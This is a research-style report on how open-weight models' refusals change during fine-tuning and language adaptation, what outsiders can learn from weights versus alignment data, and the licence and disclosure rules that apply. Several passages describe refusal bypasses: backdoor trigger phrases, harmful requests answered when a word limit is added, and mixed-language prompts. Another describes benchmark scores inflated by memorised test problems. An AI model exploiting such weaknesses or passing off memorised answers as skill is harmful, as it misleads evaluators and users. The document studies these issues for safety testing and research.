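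Harmless fine-tuning can then weaken the refusals further. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded more often after Llama 2 and Mistral were trained on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a study that found the same kind of weakening after harmless training on a new language, and even on an invented one.

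Hawkins and colleagues measured the effect across languages. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples with Google's Gemini, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages. They then fine-tuned six small instruct models on one language at a time and gave each fine-tuned model 440 harmful requests in both English and the training language. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the smallest model in each family complied with.

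| Model and training language | English, before | English, after | Training language, before | Training language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
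| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Training in Hindi made Llama comply with harmful requests more often in English and less often in Hindi, so a test in one language could have given the wrong impression of the other. The larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, generally complied less often in English after training in other languages. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. This pattern is more worrying for anyone who tests only in English, because they would miss the increase.

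After training, Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests but also with fewer harmless ones, which suggests that the training damaged it more generally and may not have made it safer. Changes in a model's exam scores didn't reliably predict changes in its refusals.

The models in this study are small, and the larger ones changed less, so an 8B Llama might change less too. In the Basque study, neither the adapted 8B instruct model nor the original refused any of the harmless test prompts in either language, but there were only about 25 such prompts, so the test could easily have missed an occasional false refusal.

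### Adding a small set of safety examples

A few hundred safety examples can make a large difference. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and added different numbers of safety examples. An automatic judge scored the answers to 700 harmful requests from 0 (no harm) to 4.

They compared randomly selected examples with a filtered set. For the filtered set, they kept only examples in which a harmful request received a clear refusal, and drew evenly from each category of harm.

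| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Choosing examples carefully helped most when there were few of them. Another selection method lowered the score to 1.39 with only 100 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the training set (the abstract mistakenly gives 0.05). However, models trained on more safety examples also refused more harmless requests, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

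The examples are also cheap to make. Pham and colleagues spent roughly $0.70 to have GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 harmful requests from a public dataset.

The experiment shows less about restoring lost refusals than its title suggests. "Llama 2 7B" is the base model's name, and if the team used that model, the examples were mostly teaching refusals for the first time. The method also worked on Llama 3's instruct version, where increasing the number of chosen examples from 50 to 100 lowered the score from 1.14 to 0.70. These tests were all in English, and Meta's experience suggests that a team adapting Llama to a new language would need refusals in that language as well.

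### What the missing safety data costs

A team that had Meta's safety examples could translate them, have native speakers correct the translations, and add them to the training data. Without the examples, a team can write or generate its own refusals, but it has to guess which borderline requests Meta chose to refuse.

It is also hard to tell whether adaptation removed a refusal or the original model never refused. The best available evidence is how the original model responds to the same request in both languages.

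| Original model, English | Original model, new language | Adapted model, new language | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Training weakened the refusal |
| Refuses | Replies incoherently | Answers | The refusal may never have worked in this language |
| Answers | Refuses | Answers | The original may have misunderstood a harmless request |
| Answers | Answers | Answers | Meta allowed the request, or never considered it |

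The unchanged 8B model in the Basque study is probably an example of the second case. In the last case, comparing models can't help, because an answer that Meta chose to allow looks the same as one it overlooked. The safety examples could show which it was if they included similar requests.

Some people would say that the team shouldn't copy Meta's refusals anyway. An American company's judgement about how to discuss alcohol, religion or an election may be wrong for another country, and referring a suicidal person in Dakar to an American helpline doesn't help them. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a way to adapt models to languages with little text, calls for both careful translations of English data and new safety data that communities develop themselves to reflect local norms.

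This is a good argument against translating a company's safety data without review. It is weaker for requests that a model should refuse everywhere, such as those involving child abuse, but a team can use public examples for those. The private data would matter most for borderline requests, which local people may well want to decide differently. But that would be easier if they could first read Meta's choices and reject the ones they disliked.

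### A test plan

1. Test the original model before any training, then repeat the same tests on the adapted one. If possible, train with several random seeds, since one run may be unusual.
2. Write matched prompts in English and the new language. Pair each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar, so that the test catches both missing and unnecessary refusals. With 500 harmful prompts, the margin of error is at most about 4.4 points.
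3. Use a translation service for the first draft, because language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Have native speakers correct it and add requests that reflect local laws and customs.
4. Include prompts that mix the two languages if people normally speak that way. The review of low-resource languages cites a study in which mixed prompts got past GPT-4's refusals up to 40 per cent of the time.
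5. Sort the replies into refusals, useful answers, harmful answers and nonsense. If nonsense counts as safe, a model can appear to get worse simply by learning the language.
6. Add safety examples in small steps, in both languages, and stop when refusals of harmless requests start to rise.
7. Ask at least two native speakers to judge a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them. If an automatic judge scores the rest, compare its decisions with theirs separately for each language.

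## What independent researchers can and cannot test with weights alone

A team can carry out that whole test plan with only the model's weights. It would learn how often the model refuses harmless requests in each language, and whether adaptation changed this. It wouldn't learn how the original model came to refuse them, because that depends on the examples Meta used. Other research questions divide in a similar way:

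| Question about a model | What researchers need to answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does it refuse harmless requests? | Final weights |
| What happens inside it before it refuses? | Final weights |
| Can further training change its refusals? | Final weights and some new examples |
| Did the refusals appear before or after post-training? | Base and instruct weights |
| Did they come from SFT or from preference training? | A checkpoint saved between the two |
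| Which examples taught it to refuse? | Alignment data, and retraining to confirm the answer |
| Would it still refuse without one data source? | Alignment data, training code, the starting checkpoint and computing power |
| Did its training include test questions? | Data from every training stage (weights give only indirect evidence) |
| Whose judgements do its preferences reflect? | Preference data, with a record of who or what judged them |

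Meta published base and instruct weights for Llama 3.1 but no checkpoint from between SFT and DPO. Outsiders can therefore answer the first four questions about Llama 3.1 but not the fifth, which requires that checkpoint even though it doesn't strictly require any data.

Weights can also give clues about the training data. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, as is done to compute a chat vector, and used singular value decomposition to split the difference into directions ranked by size. The largest directions often corresponded to behaviour that fine-tuning had added.

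They tried this on models with backdoors, secret phrases that switch off refusals. Flagging inputs that activated the main directions unusually strongly caught 93 to 100 per cent of uses of the phrase, with false alarms below 1 per cent. For models that developers had trained to forget a topic, the method caught between 36 and 95 per cent of questions about it. Without the base model's weights, it worked perfectly on some models and little better than chance on others.

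Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found signs of training on mathematics problems, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, they could look for such examples in the public training data. For Llama and Qwen, researchers can use the same kind of evidence to make a good guess about the subject of some training examples, but not about who wrote them or how many there were.

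### Why does a model refuse a harmless request?

Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" A researcher with only the weights could do the following:

1. Change one thing at a time. If the model answers when the request has "stop" instead of "kill", the word matters.
2. Give the base model the same request, with a few sample conversations so that it continues in the right format. If it answers, post-training probably introduced the refusal.
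3. Compare the numbers inside the model for this request and for a question about killing a neighbour. If they are similar at some layer, and changing them there makes the model answer, the researcher has found part of the mechanism.
4. Fine-tune the model on harmless requests that contain "kill", and see whether the refusals stop.

The researcher could conclude that post-training left the model treating "kill" as a sign of danger, and could probably fix it. But several training histories could have produced the same weights. Annotators might have preferred refusals to such questions. The data might have included many violent requests with the word "kill" and no harmless ones. Another model might have written the answers and made the same mistake. Or the developer might have intended a very cautious model.

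With the alignment data, the researcher could search for every request containing "kill" and read the answers. If the data contained 400 violent requests and no harmless ones, the second explanation would look likely. If it contained 50 questions about computer processes, all answered with refusals, a person or an automated labeller had labelled them badly, and the record of who wrote the answers might identify the source of the error.

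The search alone wouldn't prove that these examples caused the refusal, since the model could have learned it from requests about weapons or poison. To test whether they did, the researcher would correct or remove the suspect examples, retrain from the same checkpoint and ask again, preferably with several random seeds. An outsider without Llama's data could train the Llama base model on invented examples and produce the same refusal, but this would show only that such examples can cause it.

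### A fault traced to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced the opposite mistake in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused harmful requests on their own but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The SFT checkpoint almost never did this, so the fault had to come from DPO, which used 378,341 preference pairs.

To find the pairs responsible, they ran each chosen and rejected answer through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the internal numbers over the answer's tokens, and subtracted one average from the other:

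v_pair = a(chosen) − a(rejected)

The result is roughly the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar vector for the unwanted behaviour, using answers from after and before DPO:

v_behaviour = a(answer after DPO) − a(answer before DPO)

They averaged this second vector over 150 prompts and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. In some of the pairs that matched the behaviour, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

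Xiao and Aranguri then changed 30,000 high-ranking pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and repeated the DPO training. Removing the pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers from between 7 and 8 per cent to 2.9 per cent. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers instead lowered it to 1.7 per cent. Removal is the better test of the original pairs' effect, because swapped pairs also teach the model to refuse.

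The public data also suggest how the mistake arose. The pairs came from GPT-4o's grades, as in Tülu 3, where the grades covered instruction-following but not harmlessness. If OLMo 2 used a similar rubric, GPT-4o could have given a harmful answer of under 50 words a high score for keeping to the limit.

Anyone with the weights of OLMo 2 could have discovered the behaviour by trying harmful requests with added instructions, and could test Llama the same way. But if Llama had the same weakness, they couldn't tell from its weights alone whether mislabelled pairs had caused it there too. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive model family with public post-training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

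### Searching the training text with OLMoTrace

A much quicker way to connect an answer with training data is to search that data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for three OLMo models. For the 32B version of OLMo 2, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training, including about 1.6 billion from post-training.

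The tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. It can find the longest match for a phrase by checking only the neighbouring entries. It keeps the matches made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

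In one case, OLMo solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a step of the model's calculation word for word in the post-training data. The model was therefore trained on that step, though not necessarily on the problem. The developers warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer.

Matching exact words has other limits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on passages of seven tokens, but did much worse than a competing method on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgements by the 32B OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 per cent in its decision.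 This suggests that word matching is a poor way to find the source of a judgement, though the difference may mean little because decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning.

The same problem would arise with the frozen Python process. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" could match very many documents, and OLMoTrace's filter favours rarer phrases. Searching the alignment data for similar requests would be more useful.

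### Qwen2.5 and the mathematics tests

In 2025, researchers published surprising results about reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They couldn't fully explain the results without the model's training data, which Alibaba had not released with the weights.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The paper replaced the usual reward for correct answers with several worse ones and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

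| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain in mathematics that correct rewards produced. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen, so their results might not apply to other models. Shao and colleagues repeated two such methods, one that rewarded answers matching the majority vote and one that used a single training question. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

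Shao and colleagues first suggested that training had brought out Qwen's existing habit of writing Python code while working through a problem, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without, and the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent during training. But if those two accuracies had stayed the same, even using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must have come from something else.

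Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
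| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the unfinished MATH-500 problems, against 2.4 per cent for Llama. Mathematical skill alone can't easily explain these results, given the sharp drop on newer tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attributed them to pre-training, since web text includes software repositories that contain the problems and their solutions, but they couldn't search the pre-training data to confirm this. Access to Qwen's alignment data wouldn't have answered the question either, unless the problems had also appeared there.

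They then generated arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have seen and repeated the reinforcement learning. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had only helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

Part of the apparent gain may also have come from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template made the base model much less accurate, and that reinforcement learning mostly brought it back to its score without the template. Shao's team reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training.

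### Evidence against contamination as the whole explanation

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. They used a set of puzzles called Operation. When given truncated problems from the set, neither Qwen2.5 7B nor Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could complete any of them word for word. Random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2 to 53.6 and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2, while correct rewards raised them to 82.4 and 76.0. Random rewards had no effect or did harm on puzzles that were hard for the models.

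Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also credit the strength of the model. With random rewards, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500. Training without a safeguard then made it collapse. This is weaker evidence than the Operation puzzles because, they report, that Llama's base and teacher models also showed signs of having seen MATH-500. They found no similar gain in a smaller Qwen model that might also have seen the test, which suggests that contamination alone does not produce the gain, though it may still have contributed.

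Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence against a third explanation, proposed by Shao and colleagues, that GRPO's limit on updates might make random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. The limit typically stops one update from raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but a token at 0.85 is not restricted, because its limit of 1.02 is above the maximum probability of 1. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the limit affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and Qwen often improved when they removed it. Shao and colleagues kept this explanation in their February 2026 revision, which adds that gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvement in ability.

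Researchers have also looked for memorisation inside Qwen using only the weights. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a model trained with spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, to find where the correct answers came from. They traced the recall of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting certain neurons. They did not find this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

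This is good evidence that Qwen memorised some answers, but it can't show when or from what text it did so. The study also treated MinervaMath as contaminated because Qwen's scores on it rose sharply, although Qwen could complete almost none of its truncated problems. Either the truncation test misses some kinds of leak, or random rewards helped there for another reason. A search of the training data could show which explanation is right.

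Fully open models allow a more precise test. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model can't have memorised. Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points for the checkpoint at the end of pre-training on web text. For the checkpoint after a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a late stage with more selective data, the average gain was 26.8 points. Accuracy in four of the eight runs from that later checkpoint rose from 13.5 per cent to between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent.

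The effect was erratic. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw little improvement in the finished OLMo 2.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the later checkpoint still gained more. The quality of the answers therefore can't be the full explanation, although Chen and colleagues' account would suggest that it is. Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent, while no run passed 23 per cent without the instruction. Random rewards therefore seem able to strengthen a general way of answering, even when there is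 no question to remember.

Nobody has yet removed part of the mid-training data and repeated the experiment to find out what changed the model, though this is possible with OLMo 2, whose data are public. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the cause of the gains as still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. There is good evidence that Qwen was contaminated, and this probably accounts for some of the gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can also help without contamination.

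The practical advice in the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* is less controversial. The paper recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control, and researchers can do both with weights alone. If the earlier studies had done so, Qwen's private data would have misled far fewer people.

### Do findings carry over to other models?

Researchers often study a fully open model because they can check their results against its data, and they hope the results also apply to models whose data are private. The studies of extracting alignment data and of protecting a model during language training both used OLMo 2 for this reason.

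Methods seem to carry over from one model to another better than particular findings do. Zhong and Raghunathan's comparison of weights worked on OLMo, Llama and Qwen, but found signs of different training in each. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards became effective late in the training of both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, though at different points, and never did in the smaller SmolLM2. Their experiment with random tokens gave a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, a researcher who had studied memorisation only in OLMo 2 would have missed what Yan and colleagues found in Qwen.

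Safety results need particular care because they may not carry over to other models. Unprocessed synthetic safety data protected OLMo 2 during fine-tuning but barely helped Llama 3, which had more safety to lose. Xiao and Aranguri found the same fault in the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, but these share much of their training recipe. None of these experiments includes a frontier model, so they provide little evidence about whether the results would hold for much stronger systems.

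A researcher can often test directly whether a finding about one model carries over to others. If a fault in OLMo 2 comes from judges who reward short answers regardless of harm, other models trained with similar judges should have it too, and anyone with their weights can check for it. Finding the fault in another model would make the same cause more likely there. If the test doesn't find it, the developer may have used better data, or later training may have hidden the fault.

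### Are compute and frontier access bigger obstacles?

Some people would reply that weights already support most alignment research, and that researchers lack computing power and access to the best models more than they lack data. Much evidence supports the first claim. Lambert lists Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 among the main models used for research, although fully open alternatives exist. Work on refusals, backdoors, fine-tuning and internal mechanisms does not require the developer's data.

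Whether computing power is the main obstacle depends on the training stage. Xiao and Aranguri could rank all of OLMo 2's preference pairs for about $30. Repeating DPO on a 7B model would probably cost less than $1,000, judging by the GPU time for Tülu 3. A university group could afford several such experiments on Llama 3.1 8B if Meta released the preference pairs and the SFT checkpoint, so the private data are the bigger obstacle at this stage. But few groups could repeat pre-training on trillions of tokens to test the effect of removing one source, so for most, open pre-training data are mainly useful for searching.

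Access to weights matters most for behaviour that only the strongest models show. Someone studying how an AI agent acts during a day of unsupervised work needs a model that can do the work, and having all the preference data for a 7B chatbot wouldn't change that. With only the weights of such a model, as with Llama, they could watch the agent take a shortcut and perhaps find the mechanism responsible, but they couldn't check whether training had rewarded the shortcut.

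## What licences and laws allow and what developers must disclose

A team without a developer's alignment data can train on text generated by the released model, if the licence permits it. Licences differ on this, even between two versions of Llama released three months apart. The team may also learn something about the original data from the public summaries that the European Union and California now require.

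### Training on a model's outputs

Under Meta's licence for the April 2024 version of Llama 3, users may not use the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 3 itself and models derived from it. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, found that Meta dropped this ban in the July licence for Llama 3.1. Under that licence, people may train other models on Llama 3.1's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama".

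The permissive licences Apache 2.0 and MIT have no rule about outputs.

Suppose a team uses Magpie to generate 300,000 requests and answers, then fine-tunes a Qwen base model on them to make a Wolof assistant. What it may do depends on which model wrote the data:

| Data written by | May the team train the Qwen model on it? | Condition if the team releases the result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (April 2024) | No | Does not arise |
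| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Yes | The name must begin with "Llama" |
| A model under Apache 2.0 or MIT | Yes | None from that model's licence |

The team could still train Llama 3's own base model on data from Llama 3 Instruct, as Xu and colleagues did. But it probably couldn't use Llama 3 to grade another model's answers for training Qwen, because the ban covers any use of Llama 3 to improve another language model.

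Under the Llama 3.1 licence, the team might have to give its released model a name like "Llama Wolof", even though the model contains no Llama weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives a similar example, in which a developer trains a new model on synthetic text from Llama 3.1 405B. The naming rule doesn't apply if the team keeps the model to itself.

The April licence is less clear on two points. Meta's FAQ describes the ban as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the licence mentions only large language models. A small classifier that detects unsafe requests in Wolof would therefore comply with the licence's wording but not with Meta's reading. The licence also defines "you" as the person or organisation entering into the agreement, so it may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that others made with Llama 3. A cautious team would check which model wrote the answers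 in any public dataset before using it.

Meta allows developers to fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the acceptable use policy.

### The distillation dispute

Meta acknowledges that it can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, so it would struggle to detect a breach of the April licence. The developer of a closed model can see every request and ban customers who break its terms of service.

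In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaching Anthropic's terms and its ban on access from China. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

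The smallest of these campaigns is the most relevant to alignment data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, having it grade answers against set criteria, and also had it write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. If so, DeepSeek was collecting the kind of judgements that developers keep private. Even 150,000 exchanges could matter for alignment, since Tülu 3's 8B model used only 271,409 preference pairs.

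Anthropic bases its accusations on internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, and argues in the same statement for export controls on advanced chips.

Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. It objects on safety grounds that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible for the two larger campaigns, which mostly targeted coding and tool use, because a student model can't learn refusals from data that contain none. But distillation doesn't always lose safeguards. Tülu 3 learned many of its refusals from GPT-4o's answers, and Fang and colleagues used a model's own generated examples to preserve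 its refusals.

### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The notice covers every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning".

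However, developers can satisfy the template without releasing a single example:

| Type of alignment data | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Private datasets from other companies | Names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description, with less detail for commercially licensed data |
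| Conversations with users | Whether it used them, and which services they came from |
| Answers or ratings from AI models | The names of models on the market, and some information about any others |
| Answers or ratings from people it hired | A description in words |

Almost all alignment data falls below the threshold for a "large" public dataset. A dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used in training. If a developer trained a model on 4.07 trillion tokens of public text, the size of the first pre-training stage of AMD's Instella, it could leave any dataset of up to 122 billion tokens unnamed. Instella's entire DPO stage used 0.76 billion tokens, about 1/160 of that limit.

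Developers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data. For text, they choose one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The range covers all training stages together, so readers can't tell from it how much alignment data there was.

Open-source developers must also publish the summary and have a copyright policy. Article 53(2) of the Act exempts them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. If a team modifies someone else's model enough to legally become the provider of a new one, its summary covers only the data it added and names the original model.

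The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that the amendment did not change the date for these summaries.

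Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. The summary for Llama 3.1 could well contain less about alignment than Meta's 2024 paper. A summary for Llama 3 would add more, and could show, for example, whether the 10 million human annotations were written answers, ratings or both. But Meta could leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be unreasonably hard to retrieve, as long as it explains why.

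### What two European summaries reveal

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark, a newer model. It reports that "a collection of generative AI models" produced synthetic data such as "ideal responses" and "golden training datasets", which are probably example answers for SFT. The template asks for the names of any of these models that are on the market, but Meta doesn't name any.

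In its summary for Muse Spark, Meta answers "No" in the section for other data sources, such as datasets that people labelled on commission. Elsewhere in the summary, it says that outside vendors and its own staff "curated and enriched" the data. Perhaps no human rankings went into the model, or perhaps Meta counted them under another heading, so readers can't tell from the summary whether people judged the model's answers.

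OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. It says that specialised models, including some from other companies, may have generated instruction-following and safety examples, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of office work. OpenAI's earlier models therefore probably influenced how GPT-6 Astra behaves, but the summary doesn't disclose how many safety examples there were, what instructions annotators received or what the model should refuse.

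Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grade these summaries. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, they counted 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Apertus, a publicly funded project, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Muse Spark got a C and a D+, and GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. The high marks for Apertus suggest that the form isn't the reason other summaries are vague.

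These grades are a poor guide to how well developers describe their alignment data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the scoring method, which has 242 measures. Only 28 of them concern synthetic data and other sources, the two sections where most alignment data belong. A developer could get a good grade with a thorough account of its web pages and one sentence on its human rankings.

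### California's law

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about the training data for generative AI systems they have released to Californians since 2022, including free ones (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). A team that adapts Llama might also have to comply. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other companies' models to check whether the law applies to them.

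California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets but doesn't define the term, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). It also sets no specific penalty. Mondaq reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general shortly before the law took effect, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their documents on time.

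OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* takes about a minute to read. It covers all of OpenAI's systems together and mentions alignment data only in passing, noting that "human trainers and researchers" provide some information and that OpenAI also uses synthetic data. It doesn't distinguish between models, so readers can't use it to explain why two of them behave differently. By contrast, the European form led OpenAI to name the models that wrote the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra.

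Meta has a similar page about its AI products and openly released models. Its closest description of alignment data is a remark that labels "might show things like" safety or human ratings. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) reports commissioned datasets and "synthetic distilled data".

### The US argument over open-weight models

Mark Zuckerberg has argued for fewer restrictions on training data in the United States. When Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, he complained that American developers face more of these restrictions than foreign ones, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). He also said that limiting access to foreign open models wouldn't be an effective solution. He has not argued for more disclosure, and neither of his positions would give outsiders any alignment data.

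Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) contrasts this licence with Llama's more restrictive terms. A team may train any model on Muse Glimmer's outputs, but it knows less about the model's alignment data than about Llama 3.1's. NVIDIA's page for Muse Glimmer lists the datasets' names, sizes and labelling methods as undisclosed.

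California legislators have considered going further than AB 2013 by requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed this at a hearing in December 2025. Such a rule wouldn't help researchers find out who had ranked a model's answers.

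### Why developers withhold alignment data

Alignment data are valuable to competitors. The Commission accepts this as a reason for secrecy and designed its template to protect how developers curate data and train models. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) notes that the first California filings omit details that companies consider competitively sensitive. If Anthropic's account of DeepSeek is right, rivals will go to some trouble to obtain such judgements.

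But this value falls over time. By November 2024, post-training on public data had largely matched Llama 3.1's post-training on the benchmarks the Tülu 3 team used during development, and Meta already lets competitors train on the model's outputs. Publishing the data two years after a model's release would help rivals much less than publishing it at release.

Contracts can also prevent publication. Meta bought much of its safety data from vendors, and outsiders don't know whether it has the right to release it. Lacking that right may be a good reason to withhold old data, but a company ordering new data can ask for the right to publish it and pay more if necessary. The Commission requires little detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the contracts. This makes sense for protecting copyright, but it doesn't help researchers, who aren't parties to those contracts.

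Privacy is the strongest reason for withholding some of the data. OpenAI says it may train on conversations with ChatGPT, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Users who allow this haven't agreed to let strangers read their conversations, which may be about private matters such as a divorce. Annotators may also be identifiable from an account number or from opinions they express across hundreds of answers. But these concerns don't apply to most synthetic answers, or to the instructions that annotators received. A company that pays annotators can also tell them beforehand that it will publish their work, and can remove their names.

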